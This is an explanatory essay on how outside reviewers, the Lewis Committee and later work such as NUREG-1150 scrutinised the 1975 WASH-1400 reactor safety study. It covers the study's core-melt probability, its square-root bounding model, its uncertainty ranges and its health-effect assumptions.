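# WASH-1400, the Lewis Committee and NUREG-1150: what outside review and re-analysis found in a nuclear risk estimate

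## How was WASH-1400 checked, and why was an outside review ordered?

WASH-1400 was the first full calculation of how often the core of an American power reactor might melt and what harm would follow. Its authors studied two plants in detail and combined the probabilities of individual failures to estimate how likely whole accidents were. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The AEC released a draft in August 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published the final version that October.

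The study team invited comments on the draft from government agencies, reactor makers, electricity companies, environmental groups and known critics of nuclear power. About 90 organisations and individuals sent some 1,800 pages of comments. The team answered them in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the last of the final version's eleven appendices. The team wrote that most of the comments needed no response. Some readers, for example, had asked for information that was already in the draft, but had apparently missed it because the report was so large.

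### The regulator's own staff

The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) reviewed the draft in about forty pages, after discussions with the study team and its contractors. The staff examined the assumptions one by one and sorted many of them into those that made the result too high and those that made it too low, but it did not recalculate the risk. It was in "substantial agreement with the risk conclusions", which were that the risk was very low and lower than most others that people face.

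Most of the staff's own risk estimates were lower than the study's. The staff thought the study had overstated the odds of the pipe breaks that drain a reactor of cooling water by a factor of at least ten, perhaps a hundred, because the failure rates came from oil refineries, chemical works and ordinary power stations, where pipes are inspected less. It also thought the draft's figure of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) was too high for one important accident sequence, in which two one-way valves fail and let high-pressure reactor water burst into the low-pressure emergency cooling pipes. The study team lacked data on valves that fail open, so it had used the rate at which valves leak, which is much more common, and had then assumed that the cooling pipes would certainly rupture. The staff also concluded from incident reports at ten boiling-water plants (in which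 water boils inside the reactor itself) that two backup cooling systems were out of service for maintenance about an eighth as often as the draft assumed.

The staff also thought the study had understated some risks and omitted others. It called the treatment of earthquakes "too shallow" to support the conclusion that they hardly matter, and thought that a better formula for ground shaking would raise the probability of damaging accelerations about fivefold. It wanted the study to estimate the probability of an accident in which pressure shoots a control rod out of a boiling-water reactor's core. The staff's own rough estimate was 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, and it thought this accident might dominate the risk because the consequences could be so severe. It pointed out that the study had ignored the possibility that identical backup parts share a design or manufacturing error and fail together.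 Using the median of each probability distribution instead of the mean had made the results too low by about a factor of two. The staff also found that the study had asserted the uncertainty range on its final risk figures without calculating it.

In the review it sent on 2 December 1974, the staff also asked what a fire in a cable room might do. On 22 March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once.

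The reviewers inside the agency found many errors, but their conclusion was weak. They listed errors that ran to factors of ten or a hundred in one direction and others, mostly without numbers, in the other, then declared the total about right without adding anything up. Four years later, the panel known as the Lewis Committee faced a similar pair of lists. Its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the panel could not tell whether the core melt probability was too high or too low.

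Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who had recruited Rasmussen in 1972, did not share the agency staff's confidence. In a May 1975 memo, he wrote that "probabilistic numbers 'prove' nothing" (Lochbaum, 2017, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*).

The estimated probability of a core melt fell from 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year in the draft to 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the final version, which the study team attributed to minor errors it found while rechecking its work. The team said the comments on the draft changed the predicted probability of only one accident sequence, tripling the probability of failing to stop the chain reaction in some boiling-water reactor accidents. The team also added a sequence for large electrical fires after the Browns Ferry fire, but judged its effect on the results insignificant. The lower pipe-break probabilities that the staff had urged had no visible effect on the total.

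The estimates of harm changed far more. The draft had used a wrong figure for how quickly weathering removes radioactive caesium. Correcting it raised the average number of latent cancers (those that appear years after exposure) about sevenfold, the area needing decontamination fivefold, and the area that people would have to leave tenfold. A new organ-by-organ calculation raised early illnesses sixfold. The draft's error bands ran from one third to three times the stated value. The team wrote that all but one of its results stayed within those bands, but its own list shows four that fell outside them.

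### The outside critics

The American Physical Society, the professional body of US physicists, had set up its own reactor safety study. *Nuclear reactor safety* (Lewis, 1975) presented the results of a year's work by a dozen physicists, chemists and engineers, a group Lewis had chaired. Physics Today told its readers that the group had not reviewed WASH-1400, which seems to be true of the accident probabilities. But one member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, led a subcommittee that checked how the draft handled long-term consequences, and latent cancers became the main point of conflict between the physicists and the WASH-1400 team. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Minutes of the ACRS Reactor Safety Study Working Group Meeting* (1977), a face-to-face meeting resolved the major differences. The estimate of latent cancers rose sevenfold in the final version,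 which is the clearest case before 1977 of a result changing after outsiders disputed it.

The safeguards committee, a standing panel of experts that advises the NRC, heard several of the critics on the same day in January 1977. William Rowe spoke for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's two remaining large disagreements with the study team were a factor of 4 in latent cancers and a factor of 10 in the probability that a boiling-water reactor fails to shut down when it should. Rowe thought the second might be settled within months. The EPA worried at least as much about misuse of the study's results, and urged the NRC to tightly control how people applied them. Saul Levine, who had run the study with Rasmussen and now held a senior post at the NRC, replied that the study did not claim to be useful for policy decisions and that the NRC was not using it for them.

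Another speaker, Professor J. Yellin, doubted that anyone could calculate an absolute probability of this kind, because doing so requires a complete list of the ways to fail and an estimate of how failures influence each other. He also showed graphs from a report by an EPA consultant, on which the ranges the study team had used in its model looked considerably different from those the data would suggest. Officials from the Department of the Interior complained that the team had paid too little attention to groundwater and to the geology of individual sites. They had exchanged written comments with the team but had never met it. Von Hippel had not had a chance to review the new analysis adequately but believed that the final numbers were of the right order of magnitude. Okrent, a member of the committee, asked whether the NRC's licensing staff had independently verified the study before quoting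 it in decisions.

The sharpest opposition came from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). Henry Kendall, a physicist at MIT, and Sidney Moglewer, an operations research analyst, wrote a critique of the draft, which the UCS submitted with the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974) reported that they put the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at more than 400 times the draft's figure. The study team summarised the UCS comments separately in its appendix, but the core melt probability barely changed.

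The UCS followed up in August 1977 with a book-length review of the final version. *Cambridge Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (1977), a newspaper account, quoted the review's warning of a possible 1 per cent chance of an accident that would kill nearly 100,000 people, most of them through cancer. It also quoted the review's point that saboteurs could choose a reactor near a city and a day when the wind blew towards it. The study team had deliberately left out sabotage because nobody could estimate its probability with confidence. The final version was nearly two years old by then, and the team had no later edition in which to reply. The Lewis Committee took up the argument.

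The industry also criticised the study. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research arm of the US electricity companies, published two reviews in 1975, and later maintained that the Lewis Committee had found little that these reviews had not already covered. In a point-by-point comparison, EPRI reported general agreement with the committee except on reactors that fail to shut down and on the direction of the overall error, because its analysts thought the study too pessimistic. If that is right, an organisation that was not hostile to nuclear power had identified the main technical faults before the final version or within weeks of it. The critics had no way to make the study team act on them.

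### How Congress forced the issue

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, held hearings on the study in June 1976, and his staff published a critical report the following January. On 14 March 1977 he wrote to the NRC to complain about how the study was presented. He cited a "widespread belief" that it gave a misleading impression of how certain and comprehensive its conclusions were (quoted in Bartel (2016), *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history written for the NRC). Udall asked for a group that included outsiders and critics to write a new summary.

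The NRC's chairman, Marcus Rowden, declined on 4 April. He said that the summary represented the views of the people who wrote it, and that a second summary by other people would not change that. He instead offered an independent review of the comments on the final version and of recent progress in the method. Udall gave way on the summary but wrote again on 13 June to insist that the review concentrate on what the study "does and does not tell us about reactor safety" and clearly state the study's accuracy and limitations.

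Udall had first asked for a new summary, which would have changed the report's tone but not its numbers. He got a technical review, which could examine how those numbers were produced. Lewis, whom the NRC had by now chosen as chairman, told Udall that he also thought the existing summary was defective, but that rewriting it would be futile. He made no promises about what the review would find, or that it would support the views of Udall, the NRC, the UCS or anyone else.

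The NRC approved the charter on 30 June 1977. It gave the committee four tasks:

- to clarify the achievements and limitations of WASH-1400;
- to assess the comments of other experts on it, and the replies to those comments;
- to study the current state of the method;
- to recommend whether and how the NRC should use the method in regulating and licensing reactors.

The NRC wanted a mixture of past critics, past defenders and people new to the dispute, each chosen for technical expertise.

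| Member | Post when appointed | Earlier connection |
|---|---|---|
| Harold Lewis (chairman) | Physicist, University of California, Santa Barbara | Chaired the Physical Society's reactor study |
| Robert Budnitz | Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory | Member of the Physical Society's study |
| Herbert Kouts | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Headed reactor safety research at the AEC, then all research at the NRC |
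| Walter Loewenstein | EPRI | His institute had reviewed the draft |
| William Rowe | EPA | Presented his agency's criticisms in January 1977 |
| Frank von Hippel | Physicist, Princeton University | Member of the Physical Society's study; prominent critic |
| Fredrik Zachariasen | Physicist, California Institute of Technology | None listed |

Five of the seven thus came from bodies that had already examined some part of the study. This saved time, since a newcomer would have needed months to learn the report. It also meant that the committee was partly reconsidering objections that had already been made.

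The Lewis Committee was not fully independent. Levine, whose own work was under review, first approached Lewis, redrafted the charter with him and helped him draw up the list of members. In August 1978, a month before the committee reported, Budnitz became Levine's deputy at the NRC. Lewis kept him on the committee, conceding that "people with suspicious minds" might object. He said one could question nearly every member, himself included, and rejected the idea that only people with no experience of a subject are credible. There is little sign that these ties softened the committee's findings, since the report strongly criticized Levine's study and Lewis recorded that the commissioners had never tried to influence it.

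Lewis had planned on about six months. The committee met twelve times, beginning in August 1977, and reported on 7 September 1978.

### What the committee made of the earlier checking

Lewis and colleagues held that only a systematic and deep review by other experts could give confidence in the results of a report this large, and that the review of WASH-1400 had been inadequate. The study had taken three years and millions of dollars, but outsiders had only the interval between the draft and final versions to respond. Many finished their reviews in the three years after the study ended, and some comments surfaced only when the committee took testimony. Reviewers were also scarce, because a very large fraction of the people competent to do the job worked for the reactor industry, where, the committee remarked, "there were surely some inhibitions", and few organisations elsewhere had the resources.

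The committee blamed several parties for the problems with peer comment on the study. In reactor safety, a "peer comment" had come to mean anything that anybody wrote to anybody, so serious criticism was hard to pick out from the rest. The study team had made this worse by including chapters that seemed to argue that the risks were acceptable, which invited political replies and drew effort away from the technical work. Part of the NRC staff had become defensive at best, and at worst had developed a "siege mentality". They had kept defending a calculation about control rods that the committee considered indefensible because of its bad statistics.

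The committee's most glaring example of an evaded comment was about the graphs in the summary. Reviewers had repeatedly asked the team to label the death tolls "early fatalities", because the graphs left out later deaths from cancer, but the team kept the label "fatalities".

One reviewer told the committee that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft, and he estimated that 34 of them remained in the final version. By his own breakdown, however, the team had dealt adequately with 14 points in the comments appendix and with four more through revisions, which would leave 27. He did not explain the difference. Even 27 would still be more than half of the deficiencies his company had found. The committee used such comments to illustrate the process and said that it was neither endorsing nor contradicting them.

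The committee had worked through two other examples itself. To defend its method, the study team had published a graph of 50 cases in which the failure rate predicted by fault trees (diagrams that trace a system's failure back to combinations of faults in its parts) was within a factor of 4 of the observed rate. These cases were simple devices such as meters and switches, in which one component with a known failure rate decides the outcome. Fault trees are useful for combining many components, and these cases hardly tested that.

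The second example concerned groundwater contamination, which the Interior Department had raised in letters without success. In an appendix written to answer its critics, the team had said that even if contaminated groundwater ran into a fairly small river, with a flow of 13,000 cubic feet a second, the peak level of radioactive strontium would be well below the legal limit. The committee checked this claim with simple arithmetic on the study's own figures. Such a river carries about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ litres a day, and the study had more than 100 curies of strontium-90 entering it daily. That gives a concentration of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹ curies per litre, about ten times the drinking-water limit of 0.3 × 10⁻⁹.

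Reviewers had trouble finding the relevant pages. The report was nearly a foot thick, with no index and no continuous page numbering. Some thirty pages on common-cause failures (several parts failing together from one cause) appeared word for word in both the main report and an appendix, and another appendix referred readers to both without saying they were identical. Each member of the committee had tried to trace how the study handled a particular subject and had been sent from the main report to one appendix after another. The committee noted that failing to follow a calculation does not show it is wrong, but a reader who cannot follow it has no grounds for believing it right. Every reviewer the committee knew of had met the same obstacle. The earlier endorsements therefore carry less weight. When the AEC's staff agreed with the study's conclusions in 1974, it had also asked for the missing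 equations, numbers and computer code.

### The quality-assurance dispute

Besides alleging errors, the UCS questioned the study team's honesty in its handling of quality assurance, the checking that a plant's builders and operators have followed its design. As evidence it cited two internal memoranda by a team member, E. Gilbert, that described two approaches. Under "Approach A" the team would look only for material showing that quality assurance was adequate, while under "Approach B" it would consider the deficiencies that inspectors had found in the field. The UCS also alleged that the team had suppressed an entire section on the subject. Daniel Ford, the UCS's executive director, told the committee that this was deliberate dishonesty and asked for an investigation.

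The committee interviewed Gilbert, corresponded with him and found one more memo. It concluded that the allegation was "without merit", because Gilbert had recommended Approach B, which could lead to an honest answer, and the team had rejected Approach A, the dishonest alternative. But the committee found it hard to comprehend that the team had ever seriously considered Approach A, and said this deserved "strong disapprobation". It said the missing section was one of many things the team had left out for various reasons. It declined to judge the integrity of the whole work by this episode.

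The committee's own account leaves more room for doubt than that verdict suggests. Gilbert favoured Approach B as a way "to reach a finding" that AEC audits had uncovered all the major deficiencies and that the plants had corrected them, so the second approach also had an intended conclusion. The explanations for the omission also differ. The study team said that the section was not germane to its task. Gilbert told the committee that the inspectors' findings ought to inspire public confidence but could also feed the "worst fears" of nuclear power's opponents, and that Rasmussen and Levine had been right to leave them out. The committee did not comment on this concern about public reaction. None of this proves dishonesty, a charge that the committee rightly said needs evidence to match its seriousness.

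Von Hippel dissociated himself from this section of the report in a one-line footnote that gave no reasons. The other six members stood by it. Elsewhere they acknowledged that they did not know how much design defects and quality assurance failures add to the probability of a core melt. They could therefore clear the team of bad faith, but could not say whether leaving these out had made its estimate too low.

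## Why did the Lewis Committee find the uncertainty understated?

The executive summary of WASH-1400, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), gave uncertainty factors of 1/5 and 5 for the probabilities of reactor accidents. The range for its core melt estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year was therefore 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. For the number of deaths, the factors were 1/4 and 4. Notes under the summary's graphs gave a wider range, 1/20 to 5, for the probability of the worst recorded disasters of other kinds, such as air crashes and dam failures. The study thus claimed more precision for an accident that had never happened than for disasters on record.

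The Lewis Committee thought the factor of 5 was too small but never proposed a replacement, and the strength of its wording varies. In its chapter on statistics, the committee wrote that it felt the factor should be larger but could not produce a different one in the short time available. In the summary, it was "certain" that the error bands were understated but could not say by how much. In the list of findings, it called the bounds "greatly understated".

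Nobody could check the range against experience. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which suggests only that the probability is not much above one in 300 a year, a limit more than sixty times the study's estimate. The study team had to calculate the probability from its parts, using failure records where they existed, simplified models where they did not, and engineering opinion as a last resort. Although the committee objected to particular steps, it accepted this approach in principle. It pointed out that nobody needs to toss a coin to know that the chance of heads is one half, and that racetrack odds, which are only the opinions of experienced people, match the results remarkably well over the long run.

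### The square-root bounding model

Because reactors have backup systems, an accident can require several separate failures. If it requires three, each with a chance of one in a hundred, and the failures are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. Multiplying the chances gives the wrong answer when a single cause can produce all three failures, and there is seldom any data on how often that happens. To fill this gap, WASH-1400 used what it called the square-root bounding model.

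The model starts from a sound idea. An analyst lists the possible models M of how a system fails, calculates the failure probability P(M) that follows from each, and assigns each a probability Q(M) of being the correct one. The overall failure probability is then the weighted average

P = Σ P(M) Q(M)

provided that the list covers every possibility and that no two models overlap. The committee accepted all of this. But the study team could not write a complete list, so it used just two models, one meant as an upper bound and one as a lower bound. It assumed that the possible values between them followed a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by ten instead of adding ten. It also assumed that the two bounds lay at equal distances from the centre on that scale. The centre is then the geometric mean, the square root of the upper bound times the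 lower bound.

The committee's main example was the control rods that stop the chain reaction in a boiling-water reactor. The team wanted the probability that three given adjacent rods would all fail, and calculated it as follows:

- A single rod fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴, a figure that came from experience.
- If the rods fail independently, the probability for all three is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹². This was the lower bound.
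- If 1 per cent of single failures take all three rods, the probability is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. This was the upper bound.
- The geometric mean is √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the team's answer, though only the kind of average has changed. The committee rounded this figure to 10⁻⁶. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," it wrote. It saw no reason to believe that the distribution was log-normal or that the upper bound mirrored the lower one, and it thought the lower bound was absurdly low.

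The absurd lower bound distorts the answer because the team used a geometric mean. An ordinary average of the two bounds would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷ whether the lower bound was 10⁻¹² or zero, but dividing the lower bound by 100 divides the geometric mean by 10. Suppose the team had asked about four rods and still assumed that 1 per cent of single-rod failures involve the whole group. The upper bound would have stayed at 10⁻⁶, the lower bound would have dropped to 10⁻¹⁶, and the answer would have fallen a hundredfold to 10⁻¹¹, although nobody had learned anything new about how rods fail together. The published answer of 10⁻⁹ also implies that only one single-rod failure in 100,000 involves all three rods. The team's upper model assumed one in 100, a figure for which the team claimed some experimental basis.

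The log-normal assumption has another odd result, which the committee did not mention. The formula above calls for the mean, but the geometric mean of a log-normal distribution is its median, the value equally likely to be too high or too low. If the two bounds mark the 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, seven times the upper bound. A distribution whose mean is above the highest value the team considered reasonable poorly describes what the team believed.

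Complete independence is also a strange assumption for equipment that the same people maintain. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, took an example from one of the two plants in WASH-1400, whose reactor keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling (a pressurised-water reactor). An operator tests three pumps in turn under one monthly procedure and may leave the discharge valves shut on all three. Once the operator has made the first two mistakes, the chance of the third is much higher than the chance of a single mistake. Three years after the committee's criticism, Samanta and Mitra still listed the geometric mean among the available models for such failures. However, they tried several distributions between the bounds instead of only the log-normal, and they calculated an uncertainty that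 allowed for the choice of model.

For such cases, the committee advised analysts to state bounds instead of a single number. The bounds should be narrow enough to be useful, and analysts should test them by varying the method of calculation and carry them through to the end of the analysis. A range from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ would have been too wide.

The square-root model had caused more fury than any other statistical issue in the study. The committee thought this was because the model was mathematically well defined, not because it mattered most to the conclusions. On more subjective questions, each side tended to end up saying that the other was wrong without being able to prove it, but outside reviewers could prove from the published text that this calculation was bad. The team had used the same square root elsewhere, including for safety systems that fail together in an earthquake.

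### The operating record of shutdown systems

One figure in WASH-1400 that could be compared with operating records was the probability that a reactor's whole shutdown system fails when needed. This differs from the probability that three particular rods fail.

In April 1978 the NRC's staff published a report on reactors that fail to shut down, and the committee thought its analysis far better than the one in WASH-1400. The analysis relied on a test at the Kahl reactor in Germany, which had shown that new relays in the shutdown circuit would not spring open when the current was cut off, because their plastic coating had not cured properly. The staff counted this as one failed shutdown system in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, or 1.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. With monthly tests, a failed system goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, about one twenty-sixth of a year,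 so the probability that the system will not work when it is needed is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The committee said this was 4 to 5 times the WASH-1400 estimate, which implies that the study's figure was between 1.2 and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

This gap is far smaller than the factor of 500 in the rod calculation, but the two measure different errors. An error of a factor of 500 in one input need not produce an equal error in the figure for the whole system, since a core contains many trios of adjacent rods and a shutdown system can fail for reasons unrelated to rods, as the relays at Kahl show. The committee still regarded the two as connected. It called the team's use of the geometric mean "most deplorable" in the analysis of shutdown failures, where the bounds were a million times apart.

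A single failure is weak evidence. A standard 90 per cent confidence interval for one event in 659 reactor-years, converted in the same way, runs from about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, and the study's figure lies inside it. The committee raised a similar objection, that Kahl might be a chance example from a large set of very rare events. However, the staff had pointed to a similar fault at the Monticello plant in the United States, which testing found before the plant began operating.

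The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff put its own estimate at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand. Since it expected five to eight events a year that would require a shutdown, it calculated about 2 × 10⁻⁴ potentially serious failures per reactor-year, and recommended an objective of 10⁻⁶. The industry disagreed. *Anticipated transients without scram*, an article on EPRI's technical work, defended the kind of component model that WASH-1400 had used. It argued that such models give probabilities close to those from historical data and predict significantly more failures than have occurred.

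The comparison gives the committee only limited support, because a four- to fivefold gap is no larger than the uncertainty the study team stated for its final probabilities. The result suggests that the study's figure was too low for this kind of failure, but it cannot by itself show that an uncertainty factor of 5 was too narrow.

### Uncertainties that never reached the final range

To find the uncertainty of a final answer, an analyst gives every input a range and carries all the ranges through the calculation. The study team did this only in part. The committee named three omissions: the control rods, where the square root had hidden the spread between the bounds; some of the ways the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, can fail; and the biological effects of radiation.

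Treating one uncertain probability as exact can greatly understate the uncertainty in the probability of an accident. The error factor is the number by which the median is multiplied and divided to give the ends of the range. When independent log-normal quantities are multiplied, the squares of the logarithms of their error factors add. Suppose an accident requires three failures, and the probabilities of two of them have an error factor of 3. If the analyst treats the third probability as exact, the product has an error factor of 4.7, close to the 5 in WASH-1400. If the third instead has an error factor of 1,000, which means its bounds are a million times apart, the product has an error factor of about 1,200. The effect on the total core melt probability would be smaller, because many other accident sequences contribute to it, and the committee did not try to calculate it.

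The team also extended its results to 98 other reactors after studying only one pressurised-water and one boiling-water reactor in detail. It made some allowance for local population and weather, but did not estimate the uncertainty this extension added. In the boiling-water reactor the team chose, the recirculation pumps stopped automatically if the reactor failed to shut down. This feature cut the calculated probability of a core melt in such an accident by a factor of 10, which was more than the whole stated error factor. Many reactors lacked it in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. The pressurised-water reactor also belonged to a class with substantial protection against failed shutdowns, and many others were thought to be more vulnerable. For this kind of accident, both plants were therefore safer than many of the reactors they represented. This is probably the most serious item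 on the committee's list after the square root, because failed shutdowns belonged to the group of accidents that dominated the risk from boiling-water reactors.

The data were often "very skimpy", and the team sometimes derived an entire distribution from a few points. The committee did not blame the team for using the data available, but said that the uncertainty from such data is correspondingly large and has to show in the result. Estimates of how often pipes fail, for instance, spanned several orders of magnitude. The team also borrowed failure rates from outside the nuclear industry. The committee called this the best anyone could do, but it took engineering judgment to decide whether a part that works well in an ordinary plant would also work in the extreme conditions of a reactor accident.

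Other faults had little effect on the results. WASH-1400 sorted releases of radioactivity into categories, then "smoothed" the probabilities by adding to each category 10 per cent of the probability of each of its neighbours. A category with a probability of 10⁻⁹ next to one with 10⁻⁶ would rise to about 10⁻⁷, with nearly all of the new value coming from the neighbour. The committee called the procedure "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong", but found that its numerical effect was not large. The smoothing also made the risk look higher, and the committee remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had made the risk look lower.

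Critics had also objected that the study gave medians instead of means. The median of a log-normal distribution is always smaller than the mean, so readers who mistook the medians for means thought the study predicted fewer failures than it did. The committee treated this as a presentation problem, since anyone who knows the median and the spread can calculate the mean.

The committee's chairman, Lewis, later took a harder line in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (1985). He argued that analysts cannot correctly add median probabilities, either across accident sequences to get a total for core melt or across reactors to get the risk to society, because medians, unlike means, are not additive. For ten accident sequences, each with a median probability of 10⁻⁶ and an error factor of 10, the medians add up to 10⁻⁵ and the means to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Lewis called the error substantial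 when the uncertainties are large. He also found that combining the probabilities properly reduces the uncertainty of the total, so this correction raises the estimate but narrows its range. Most of the committee's other corrections would widen the range.

### What the committee defended

Critics had complained that the study team fitted a log-normal curve to almost everything. The committee agreed that some of the data did not look at all log-normal, and that on some graphs all the points lay on one side of the fitted curve. It attributed this to haste or sloppiness. But none of the fits it had seen was likely to be wrong by more than a factor of two, or at most three, so it accepted the log-normal as a reasonable summary of most of the data. For the control rods, however, the team had no data between its two bounds, so the result depended on the shape of the curve it chose.

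The committee also defended the use of subjective probabilities, without which the team could have drawn no numerical conclusions. The team had guessed the probabilities of individual steps rather than of a core melt itself, and for many steps the guesses came from engineers who knew that type of event. The committee was worried only about events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel. It wanted the team to mark these clearly and treat any result that depended on them with extra caution. It took a similar view of simplified models. It thought most would not give wildly different answers, but found the team's treatment of repair times in the Browns Ferry fire extremely dubious.

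The Lewis Committee accepted the use of subjective probabilities on the condition that the study team identify them and say how far they could be trusted. The team had not done this. Readers of WASH-1400 often could not tell a measured probability from an opinion or a model's output, which the committee found "quite annoying".

### Health effects and the choice of experts

The committee attributed the narrow uncertainty range for the harm from an accident to the people who had produced it. The study team had relied on an advisory group of physicians, geneticists and other specialists to estimate the effects of radiation and their uncertainty. The evidence was poor. Most of the useful human data came from the atomic bombings, accidents and exposures that occurred before people understood the danger, and often involved much higher doses than most people would receive after a reactor accident.

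The estimate of early deaths depends mainly on the dose that kills half of those exposed within 60 days. The team used 510 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), assuming that the whole country's medical resources would go to the victims. The committee thought such an effort likely, but noted that nobody had demonstrated it or even planned it well. With minimal treatment, that dose falls to 340 rads, and about three times as many people die. Even for patients who receive good care, experts' estimates ranged from about 400 to 600 rads, enough to double or halve the number of deaths. The committee judged 510 as reasonable as any other figure.

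Experts disagreed more about cancer. The team had assumed that a given dose adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever the existing rate (the absolute-risk model). The rival relative-risk model assumes that radiation multiplies the existing rate, which climbs steeply with age. Applying the relative-risk model to all cancers would multiply the study's estimate by about 1.5 if the effect lasted 30 years, and by 4 if it lasted for life. Researchers could not settle the question from the data, because most of the bomb survivors and uranium miners in the studies were still alive. Leukaemia seemed to tail off after about 30 years, but many other cancers did not.

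The team had also assumed that low doses received slowly do less harm, and had cut the estimated effect to as little as a fifth. The 1972 National Academy of Sciences report, apparently the team's starting point, had made no such reduction, although it acknowledged that it might be overestimating the risk. Most of the radiobiologists the committee encountered favoured some reduction, but they did not agree on its size or when it should apply.

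The study's upper limit for cancer deaths was a factor of 3. The committee concluded that an upper limit of about 5 times the study's cancer figures, and certainly no more than 10, would cover most of the scholarly disagreement about low dose rates. It never suggested a wider range for core melt. The committee accepted that everyone on the health team had made a full and honest effort. But their views did not cover the full range of scholarly opinion, and this led them to state a narrower uncertainty than they otherwise would have.

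The finding has limits, because the committee members were by their own account not biologists and based their sense of the range partly on talking to people in the field. The range of expert opinion can also be narrower than the uncertainty about the facts, because experts can agree and still be wrong. A broader panel would have corrected the first problem the committee found, but its range might still have been too narrow to contain the truth.

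Several other inputs to the harm calculation had no stated uncertainty. The team assumed evacuation would be ineffective a third of the time, and most of the calculated early deaths came from those cases. The committee thought ineffective evacuation might well be the average outcome, which would roughly triple the early deaths. The final version also used new figures for converting exposure into dose, which helped reduce inhaled radioactivity from the main cause of early deaths to a minor one. As far as the committee knew, neither of the main radiation protection bodies had reviewed these figures.

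### What a wider range does to the expected number of accidents

The committee's two main conclusions about core melt were that the probability might be too high or too low and that its range was too narrow. Widening the range without moving the median raises the mean, because a log-normal distribution stretches much further above its median than below it. The mean determines how many accidents to expect across many reactors, so a wider range implies more accidents even if the median stays the same.

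The committee did not work this out itself. If the error factor EF marks the 5th and 95th percentiles, the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(EF)/1.645, and the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2). The table applies these formulas to the study's 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and to a fleet of 100 reactors.

| Error factor | 5th to 95th percentile, per reactor-year | Mean divided by median | Expected core melts per century, 100 reactors |
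|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 8.5 | 4.2 |

A reader who mistook the median for the mean would expect 0.5 core melts per century. With an error factor of 30, the expected number is more than eight times that, even though the median, the study's best-known number, is unchanged. This result assumes a log-normal distribution, which nobody had tested that far from the median.

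The factors of 10 and 30 are illustrations. The committee gave no replacement for the factor of 5, and its report contains no basis for choosing one. Finding one would have required giving each input a range that reflected its actual uncertainty and rerunning the whole calculation, which the NRC eventually did for five plants in NUREG-1150, a study it completed in 1990. The operating record in 1978 was also too short to show which factor was right. Even at the top of the widest range in the table, 300 reactor-years would have produced an average of only 0.45 core melts, so a record with none would not have been surprising.

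## Which causes of accidents might the study have missed?

WASH-1400 calculated the probability of a core melt by adding up the probabilities of the accident sequences that the study team had identified. Any sequence the team missed added nothing to the total or to its uncertainty, so even a wide range for every input would not have covered it. Lewis and colleagues treated this as the problem of completeness.

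Nobody can list every accident sequence, because a reactor has so many interconnected parts that the possible paths from a first fault to a final outcome may number in the billions. The committee therefore thought it superficial to object that all such analyses are incomplete "by definition". The important question is how much risk the missing sequences add in total, and the committee counted an omission as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

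Omissions that are trivial individually can matter when added together. A sequence with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year is one five-hundredth of the study's total of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but a thousand such sequences would add 10⁻⁴ and triple the total. The study team said that the sequences it had identified and then discarded were small even when added together. The committee saw no reason to doubt this, but did not check it.

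The committee could judge unidentified accident sequences only from experience, and its members disagreed about what that experience meant. Since 1975, analysts had recalculated several sequences without finding a new one that would double or triple the risk. If the study had missed a major type of accident, the early stages of such an accident might by then have begun to appear in operating plants, but nobody had recognised any, with the possible exception of the Browns Ferry fire. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences would multiply the total risk by a small factor at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

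Von Hippel went further in two footnotes. He doubted that anyone could use the method on something as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that the total probability of a core melt, from known and unknown sequences, was well below the upper limit set by operating experience. That limit was about one in 300 per reactor-year in 1978. He did not claim that the probability was that high, and he named no missing accident. But his doubt is hard to answer, because any figure far below the limit depends on the list of sequences being nearly complete, and reactors had not run long enough to show that it was.

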